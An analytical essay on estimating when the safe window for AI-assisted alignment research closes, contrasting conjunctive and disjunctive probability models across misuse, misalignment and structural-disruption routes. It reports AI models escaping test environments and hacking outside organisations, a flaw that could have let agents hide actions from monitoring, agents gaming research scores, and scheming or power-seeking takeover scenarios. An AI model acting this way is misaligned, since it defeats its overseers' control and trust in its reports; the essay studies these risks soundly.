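# Conjunctive and disjunctive estimates of when the safe period for AI-assisted alignment ends

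## The window for AI-assisted alignment and two ways to estimate its end

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, and how to tell whether a given system does. Much of it is experimental. For example, researchers train a model to hide a goal and then check whether their auditing methods find it, or they trace which internal parts of a model produce a false answer. Other work is closer to philosophy, such as defining what makes a system an agent, or arguing from many pieces of partial evidence that a new model is safe to release. The field is young, and nobody has yet shown how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human experts.

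Many people in the field now expect AI to do a large share of this research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones. In the second, AI systems that people can use safely speed up work on making their successors safe. If the first loop runs at machine speed while the second depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, the safety work falls behind. A long global pause would also solve this, but Carlsmith doubts that anyone can count on one.

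OpenAI turned the idea into a company programme in 2023. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever aimed to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, within four years. In February 2026, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role in safety work.

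*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how such a plan would run. It begins with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on techniques for aligning the next model, Agent 1, and on estimating the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming either. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent 2. Humans hand over more of the research each round. The hope is that each model can do the work needed to align the next if the next is only a little more capable.

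Some of this is already happening. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, each of which tries to fix one known fault in another model, such as deception or flattery. The best of the agents' methods could beat ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The humans had up to eight hours each and one try, so the comparison somewhat favours the agents. More importantly, the fixes were judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. It is much harder to judge whether a whole body of evidence shows a new model to be safe, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement of such questions is systematically flawed.

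All of these plans depend on there being a window, a period in which AI systems are useful for alignment research but not yet catastrophically dangerous. The podcast notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) attribute to Cotra the closely related idea of a potentially short period in which AI can greatly accelerate AI development but is not yet beyond human control. The length of the window determines how much research the systems can do in it, and therefore how much of the problem people can responsibly leave to them.

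### Why a useful period should come first

The window might not exist, because AI systems could in principle become dangerous before they become any good at alignment research. Carlsmith argues that they probably will not. His argument depends on a milestone that he calls, following Leike, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labor that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

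He reasons that building an alignment MVP should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. It may well be much easier. People may still supervise the research after this milestone and step in when they see a problem.

Carlsmith expects that AI systems capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of alignment research at the top human level. Such systems would need to outmanoeuvre the people and institutions trying to contain them. He adds that rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves, presumably because they too would want successors that serve their goals. So somebody would probably have systems that could serve as alignment MVPs for at least some time before a loss of control.

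This is a reasonable argument for a modest conclusion, but the word "eventually" is a weak point, because an AI could seize control first and work out how to align its successors later, or never. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that its failure to do so would be no comfort to humans. The order in which abilities arrive is also uncertain. Developers find it easiest to train AI on tasks where success can be measured with a clear number, and Carlsmith considers the possibility that skill at research that can't be scored this way comes only as a by-product of much more powerful and general training. The most valuable alignment work would then become available late, from systems already more likely to scheme.

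A scheming system that could do good alignment research might also deliberately do it badly or withhold it. In a reply to a commenter, Carlsmith concedes that rogue AIs could have an advantage over AIs working on alignment, because humans would place handicaps on the latter that a rogue system could escape. The argument also covers only loss of control. People who misuse an AI system to cause a catastrophe may need only its help with a weapon, which it could give without being any good at alignment research.

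Experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that AI systems become useful well before they match top experts, which would open the window earlier. This does not establish how long the window lasts, and Carlsmith notes that even if the ability arrives before the loss of control, how early it arrives still matters a great deal. In 2025 Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that models able to automate much of AI research and development were plausibly a couple of years away, and that these models would take on the first autonomous alignment projects on which much depends. If so, the models that make the window useful could also shorten it.

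### Multiplying stages and combining routes

Estimating when the window ends means estimating the probability of a closing event, which is the event or crossed risk level that an estimator counts as the end. Estimators commonly break that probability into parts in one of two ways. In a conjunctive framing, the closing event requires several conditions together, while in a disjunctive framing, any one of several routes, or causal paths, can lead to it. The EA Forum reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each from the general debate on AI catastrophe. In an earlier report, Carlsmith requires six conditions to hold at once. In an essay, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares lists several conditions, any one of which is enough for disaster.

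The entry also gives the bounds that explain why the two framings produce different estimates. The probability that several conditions all hold is at most that of the least likely condition, while the probability that at least one holds is at least that of the most likely. Adding conditions can only lower the first probability and raise the second.

The rule for conditions that must all hold is the chain rule. For three of them it reads:

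P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a hypothetical route to catastrophe has three stages, all of which must occur. A thief copies a dangerous AI model from its developer (A), gets it running without its safeguards (B), and uses it to cause a catastrophe (C). Within some fixed period, the theft has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, the thief has a 40% chance of getting the model running without its safeguards, and if that works too, a 30% chance of causing the catastrophe. The probability of the whole route is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%.

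The rule is exact even when the stages are not independent, but each number after the first must be a conditional probability, the chance of that stage given that all the earlier ones have happened. It is easy to use unconditional probabilities by mistake, and the resulting estimate can be far too low. Before anyone knows whether a theft will occur, the chance that a thief ends up running the model without safeguards is 20%, and the chance of the final catastrophe is 6%. An estimator who multiplies those figures by the 50% chance of theft counts the theft three times and gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.06, or 0.6%, a tenth of the correct 6%.

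For routes of which any one is enough, the easiest way is to work out the chance that every route fails and subtract it from one. If the routes are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With three routes at 20% each, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so the chance that the window closes is 48.8%. Adding the three probabilities would give 60%, which is too high because it double-counts futures in which two routes succeed and triple-counts those in which all three do. With six such routes, the sum would be 120%, which is impossible for a probability, while the correct rule gives about 74%. The difference hardly matters for very small probabilities, since three routes at 1% each add up to 3% and the correct figure is 2.97%.

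Adding the probabilities does work when no two of the events can happen together. Only one route can be the first to close the window (setting aside exact ties), so an estimator can add up each route's probability of closing it first. An estimator can't do the same with each route's probability of succeeding at some point in the period, since more than one route may succeed. People switch between these two kinds of probability without noticing.

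The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent. If one underlying cause makes the three 20% routes always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 20%. Depending on how the routes are related, that chance can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

### The same event from the other side

Within a given period the window either closes or stays open, so the probabilities of these two outcomes add up to 100%. A conjunctive account of one outcome, in which several conditions must all hold, is therefore also a disjunctive account of the other, which happens if any of those conditions fails.

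If the invented theft is the only route, the window closes only if all three stages succeed, so a single failure keeps it open. There is a 50% chance that no theft happens, a 30% chance that a theft happens but the thief fails to remove the safeguards, and a 14% chance that the thief removes them but causes no catastrophe. These add up to a 94% chance that the window stays open, which matches the earlier 6% chance that it closes. With three separate routes that each have a 20% chance of success, any one success closes the window, so it stays open only if all three fail.

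An estimator with consistent beliefs gets the same answer from both layouts. People disagree about which outcome to treat as the conjunction, that is, whether the window closes only if many things go wrong together or stays open only if many things go right together.

Two papers on the destruction of humanity, a much more severe event than the end of the window, show how much an estimate can depend on this. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne name four layers of protection. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the goals of powerful AI systems might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so they calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the conditional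 probabilities of each failure.

If each of the four layers has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is one in ten thousand. At 50% per layer it is 6.25%, and at 10% it is about 66%. A conjunctive estimate of risk is therefore not necessarily low. Cappelen and colleagues use theirs to challenge optimists. If the first two layers together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, keeping the total risk under 5% requires at least 75% confidence that one of the remaining two will work.

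Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, arrange things the other way round. They divide events that kill all or almost all humans into those with an intent to kill behind them, on the part of states, institutions, individuals or AI itself, and those without. This gives five pathways, and they point out that human survival logically requires preventing all five. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that humanity will prevent each one, given that it has prevented those before it on the list. The product is 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of destruction. (The 90% is an illustration here, as it is in the strongly optimistic case of Cappelen and colleagues.)

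Being 90% confident at every step therefore gives either 0.01% or 41%. The two papers are compatible because their steps differ. A layer of protection has to protect humanity from every danger at once, while preventing a pathway removes one danger and leaves the other four, so being 90% sure of a layer is a much stronger claim. But someone who sees only one of the lists, and fills it in with figures that feel suitably confident, may not notice how much the list's structure affects the answer.

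The optimistic case for automating alignment research is also conjunctive. Agent 0 judges whether Agent 1 can be trusted, Agent 1 helps to judge Agent 2, and so on, and the plan in its pure form needs every judgement to be right. If each handover has a 95% chance of being sound given that the earlier ones were, there is about a 60% chance that ten in a row will all be sound. Smaller steps between models should make each handover safer, but they also require more handovers.

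The layout also determines which side has to explain itself. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, observes that debates about AI risk normally assume survival and ask how catastrophe could happen, whereas their framework starts from destruction and asks what would prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as an advantage because people tend to object that stories of destruction are speculative, and their framework exposes stories of survival to the same objection. This is a fair point about scrutiny, but it doesn't make the list more accurate.

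### Real failures mix the two

Both framings are simplifications, as the EA Forum entry notes. A disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is true. Engineers have long had a method for such mixtures, called fault tree analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* explains it using probability and Boolean algebra, the algebra of AND, OR and NOT. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough.

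The tree for the window plausibly has an OR at the top and a series of ANDs in each branch. The theft route still has a probability of 6%. In a second invented route, a developer trains a scheming model (40%) and the safety assessment wrongly clears it for release (50%, given that the model is scheming), which gives a probability of 20%. If the two routes are independent and the estimator counts such a release as closing the window, the probability that the window closes is 1 − 0.94 × 0.80, or about 25%.

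The 6% figure is correct as the probability of theft, but it is only a lower bound on the probability that the window ends, as is any estimate that follows a single route. Disjunctive estimates can go wrong in a similar way, because the 20% for the second route is itself a product of the probabilities of its stages. Anyone who assigns such a figure without looking at the stages hasn't done the multiplication that would show whether it is believable.

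A fault tree also needs a precisely defined event at the top, and "the window closes" is still too vague. One estimator may take it to mean a catastrophe, while another may take it to mean the first release of a model that could cause one. Such a release is a stage on the way to a catastrophe, so the choice of top event determines how many stages' probabilities must be multiplied.

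## Choosing the closing event and listing the routes to it

An estimator can put the end of the window at several different points. The latest is a catastrophe. An earlier one is the arrival of a capability that makes a catastrophe feasible, even if nobody uses it. The window could also end when people can no longer trust the alignment research that AI systems produce, or when researchers lose access to those systems because a company pauses its work, locks a model away or has to obey a new law.

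Three people who accept all the figures in the hypothetical theft can still give different estimates of the chance that the window closes. The chance is 50% if the closing event is the copying of the model, 20% if it is the model running without safeguards, and 6% if it is the catastrophe. Their disagreement will look like one about how dangerous AI is, although it is only about which event counts as closing the window.

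A catastrophe needs the most stages, since someone or something must have the means to cause it, use them and get past every defence. A dangerous capability arrives as soon as one developer trains a strong enough system. Research becomes untrustworthy when the systems produce flawed work, by accident or on purpose, and the people checking it miss the flaws. A single decision at one company can end access. Events that need fewer stages tend to get higher probabilities and earlier dates, even when the estimator is no more pessimistic.

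For someone planning alignment research, the arrival of the capability is probably the most useful closing event. It fits the definition of the window, and it comes early enough for people to act on a forecast. But nobody observes it directly. Developers infer it from tests, and outsiders may interpret the same tests differently. It is even harder to tell when research has stopped being trustworthy. If reviewers notice the flaws, they will discard the work and look for the cause. The danger comes from flaws they miss, so a forecaster could correctly predict when research stops being trustworthy without anyone finding out.

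The four events also differ in how easily people can undo them. Lost access is the easiest to restore. Extinction is final, though a society might recover from a smaller catastrophe. A capability is close to permanent because the knowledge of how to build such a system remains, but a company can withdraw a particular model if nobody has copied its weights (its learned numbers). Researchers could regain trust in AI research with better auditing methods or by going back to an older model they understand, though this gets harder if they have already used the flawed work to train a successor.

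If the closing event is reversible, the estimator also has to say how long it must last to count. The chance that some company pauses its frontier work at some point before 2030 is much higher than the chance that a pause is in force on the first day of 2030. Someone who counts any pause as closure will conclude that the window closed several times in 2026.

Routes are easiest to list when catastrophe is the endpoint, because the earlier closing events can then end a route before it reaches catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names three dangers: loss of control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. These correspond roughly to the routes of misalignment, misuse and structural disruption.

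### Misuse

A catastrophe through misuse has four stages. An AI system must have the capability to give decisive help with mass harm. Someone must have access to the system without working safeguards. That person must have the intent to cause mass harm, and society's defences, from police work to vaccines, must fail. The chain rule then gives:

P(misuse) = P(capability) × P(access given capability) × P(intent given both) × P(failed defence given all three)

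The capability stage is poorly defined until the estimator specifies who is using the system. A model that saves a trained virologist some time may be useless to a beginner, and there are far more beginners.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers let 77 of them use the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

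Those percentages represent four and five people, so the main result can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. The models of mid-2025 probably helped a little, but they probably did not triple anyone's chances of success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

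The effect was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where the work stayed on a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Answering correctly about a laboratory procedure and carrying out the procedure appear to be separate stages, so an estimator who takes results from the first as evidence of the whole capability will get too high a probability.

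Both studies measure beginners, and the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, considers stronger models and more capable users. It judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but does not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Someone who takes CB-2 as the closing event would say the safe period had not ended in June, while someone worried about well-resourced groups and known weapons might not.

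OpenAI has declared that one of its models crossed its top threshold for cyber capability. In August 2026 it said that its upcoming model Astra may have reached the critical level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on dangerous capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in a post titled *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began releasing the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

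If OpenAI's threshold marks the end of the window, the window for cyberattacks closed on 1 September. But the threshold covers only the first of the four stages. OpenAI is trying to block the second by restricting access, and the designation doesn't measure how many people with access want to cause mass harm, or how well the defenders of hospitals and power grids would cope. AI may help the defenders too. A forecast of capability and a forecast of catastrophe could therefore give very different numbers for the same model and both be accurate.

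### Misalignment

The misalignment route also has four stages, but here the AI system itself is the source of the harm. It must have the capability to escape or overpower human control, and it must have harmful aims, meaning aims whose pursuit would lead it to do so. It must get an opportunity, such as a connection to the outside world or a gap in the monitoring. Then correction must fail, so that people do not notice in time or can't stop it:

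P(misalignment) = P(capability) × P(harmful aims given capability) × P(opportunity given both) × P(failed correction given all three)

Until recently, estimators had little evidence beyond thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. In 2026, AI systems from four large developers broke into the computers of real organisations. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

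KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at the other developers. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that Claude had hacked three organisations, which Anthropic staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company. In September, Google reported that Gemini had got into three companies the previous May. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

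These incidents are good evidence that AI systems get opportunities, because developers at several companies meant to confine their systems and repeatedly failed. But many of the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so they are not fully independent. They are weaker evidence about capability, because breaking into a company falls far short of defeating every attempt to regain control.

Aims are the hardest stage to judge. A model that goes beyond the permitted targets in a hacking exercise set by its developer has done something dangerous, but it may not have any goal that conflicts with human interests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August and concluded that it seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. Such an aim is worrying even without a wish to harm people, because a more capable system might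 do much more damage in pursuit of something equally petty.

Correction worked, but slowly. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Google disclosed the May break-ins four months later, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

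A scheming system that escaped detection would not appear in any of these reports, so an estimator should not read the record of successful corrections as a 100% success rate. It is also unreasonable to treat each incident as a near-catastrophe. If a developer reviews over a hundred thousand runs and finds three break-ins, the break-ins are serious but also rare.

Whether any of this counts as a closing event again depends on the definition. If the window ends the first time an AI system acts outside its developer's control and harms a third party, it had ended by May 2026. If it ends when such a system can cause a catastrophe that people cannot stop, these incidents do not show that it has ended.

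### Structural disruption

AI might also cause damage without any attack or escape. Many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken the institutions and economies a society depends on, until they can no longer deal with the next problem.

This route depends on the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The decisive hypothesis, which is the usual one, concerns abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The standard example is a superintelligence that turns on its makers. In the accumulative hypothesis, her alternative, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Even a modest trigger can do this because the system is already fragile and failures in one part spread to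 others.

Her examples of the smaller harms include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers. On the accumulative view, these are possible early steps towards an existential catastrophe, although people often class them as social or ethical risks, separate from existential risk.

An estimator can write this route as stages too: AI causes repeated disruptions, institutions fail to recover between them, resilience falls below some critical level, and a shock arrives while it is there. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if each is conditional on the earlier stages. But the stages have no clear order. Unemployment may weaken a government, a weaker government may regulate AI badly, and bad regulation may cause more disruption. A single probability for "institutions fail to recover" would have to cover that whole process, and few people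 have a good basis for choosing one.

The critical level is also a problem. Kasirzadeh suggests that setting one would take risk assessment, historical precedents, expert consensus and regular monitoring, but she leaves others to work out its value. Without that value, an estimator can't say when the route is complete, and two people might disagree about whether a country had reached the critical level in a given year.

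Her paper is about existential catastrophe, but the window could close by this route long before one. Even without a collapse, companies might cut their safety research in a severe recession, or a government in crisis might take over the most capable systems for other purposes. Replacing "society loses its resilience" with something observable would help in estimating the window. One option is a year in which fewer than some set number of researchers can use frontier systems for alignment work.

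An estimator can learn very little about this route from a single disruption. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That was not a catastrophe, but the accumulative hypothesis is about whether hundreds of such events, along with more serious ones, add up faster than people adapt to them.

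The route also overlaps with the other two. A large AI-assisted cyberattack counts as misuse and a long run of small ones counts as structural disruption, but no natural threshold separates the two. An estimator who doesn't set one will count some futures twice.

### Pauses and lost access

The remaining closing event, lost access, can happen even if none of these routes is completed. In 2026 it happened mostly because companies reacted to the early stages of one of them.

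Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and covered training as well as internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the faults they found, and resumed on 1 October.

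At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the decision. The delay was still in force at the start of December, and Anthropic says that it will extend it if its safety and security work has not progressed far enough by January. UNN also reports that the company has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and suspended the public release of new ones.

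These measures affect alignment research very differently. When a company stops running its models, it stops the research that depends on them. When it only delays training the next model, researchers keep the systems they have and the more dangerous systems arrive later, which lengthens the window. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that restricts the dangerous use of a new frontier model, barring the company from using it to improve its successor during the first 14 days after training. Mynavi News reports that the company will still use the model for safety and security research in that time, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

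An estimator who lists "a pause" as another way for the window to close, alongside misuse and misalignment, may get the direction of its effect wrong, because a pause can make the other closing events less likely. A pause belongs on the list only if it keeps researchers from using the systems, and the entry needs to specify a minimum length.

Longer restrictions are possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants laws that slow it down. According to Mynavi News, his proposals would let the authorities block the training or internal use of a model that poses unacceptable risks, and would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A ban on internal use could end access to a model for months or years, while a waiting period like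 the 14-day one at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, would not restrict alignment research. UNN attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 he proposes to competitive pressure. If that is right, voluntary pauses will probably stay short.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. The same is true of the length of the safe period, because companies and governments respond to incidents and their responses change the probability being estimated. It is therefore worth stating whether an estimate assumes that they will carry on as they are or react as they did in 2026.

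### How far the window is open

The window also depends on how useful AI systems are and whether people can still check their work. The best evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents do alignment research by themselves.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one, standing in for humans who will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

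The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic thinks the lack of improvement may reflect the limits of an early trial that tested only one idea. It also says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success.

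In the broader August experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had the agents work on ten failures. For each one, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The 28 human researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

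The comparison favours the agents because the humans had only one try, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which score well by luck. Most of the models being repaired were also small. In a further test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

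In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks with no built-in score. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing credits. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

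The agents did all the engineering without help but failed at deciding what to do. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, reported weak negative results as findings, and stuck with approaches that were not working. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, they mostly added caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half the budget for AI models unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment for one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

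Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The contrast with the August experiment is still informative because both used Claude Opus 4.8. The model outdid experienced researchers when it had a benchmark to improve, but it could not produce a publishable paper when it had to judge for itself what would count as an answer. So the window seems to be open for alignment work with a clear measure of success and barely open for other alignment work, which includes deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a new model is safe.

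Trust in the agents' results is reasonable for now, though less secure than the scores suggest. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none became a reported result. But the system that confirmed the cheating was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Anthropic's April study raises a more distant worry, that AI systems might one day produce an "alien science" whose results people can no longer verify. The window would then have closed through loss of trust, perhaps while every benchmark was still improving.

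These experiments also lag behind the systems that companies use internally. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own work. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of the company's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which still works largely as an assistant to human researchers. METR also concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

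An estimator could adopt Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration as the closing event. This would be a cautious choice, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But it is unclear whether Anthropic's models have already crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed it. In a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, says that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looks already crossed, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy.

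Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Even those who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

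## Multiplying the stages of one route

After choosing a closing event and a route to it, the estimator lists the route's stages in the order they would occur and checks that the route requires each one. Making this list takes longer than the multiplication, and most mistakes start there. The estimator then gives each stage a probability, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The estimator multiplies these probabilities and adds the probability that the closing event happens without every stage occurring.

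A stage is necessary only if the closing event could not happen by the same route when that stage fails. In the earlier hypothetical, the thief had to get the stolen model running without its safeguards. If the thief could cause the catastrophe with the safeguards still on, that stage isn't necessary and the 6% estimate is too low. The estimate can be corrected by widening the stage to "the thief gets useful help from the model", or by keeping the stage as it is and allowing for the exceptions at the end.

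A single stage can also include several options. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats an attack that needs physical materials as a chain of steps, and an attacker can complete two of them, acquisition and delivery, in any of several ways. If there are three independent suppliers and the attacker has a 20% chance with each, the chance of getting the material is 48.8%, as with the three routes earlier. An estimator who considers only one supplier will put the stage at 20%, which makes the product of all the stages less than half what it should be.

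The allowance for what the list leaves out is a separate term:

P(closing event) = P(every stage holds) + P(closing event happens although some stage fails)

The two terms can't overlap, so adding them is exact whether or not the stages are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits existential outcomes in a similar way, into those that involve a specified catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. An estimator who omits the second group must explicitly assume that its probability is zero. In practice, estimators usually make a rough guess at this term, but leaving it out is also a guess about its value.

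### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known worked example. He estimates the probability that by 2070 AI systems permanently take power from humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. The estimate therefore covers only the most extreme outcome of one route, misalignment, and is not an estimate of when the safe period ends.

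The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world that are reasonably accurate about what gaining power would achieve.

| Premise | Probability given all earlier premises | Product so far |
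|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
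| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The 65% for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives a 20% chance that the incentives are weak, mainly because collections of narrower systems might do most of the work that seems to require planning.

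The third premise concerns only the situations that a system will actually meet. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but he finds this narrower problem much harder to think about. He considers it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would do much to solve it. Developers also have reasons to avoid deploying a system they are unsure of, including regulation and fear for their own safety.

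His 65% for the fourth premise shows how much conditioning can raise an estimate. A trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI would be an extraordinary event, and someone asked for its probability without the earlier premises might say 10%. But he is already assuming that people can build these systems, want to build them, and find the dangerous ones much easier to build, and he says the probability "goes up a lot" under those assumptions. He doesn't put it higher because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond.

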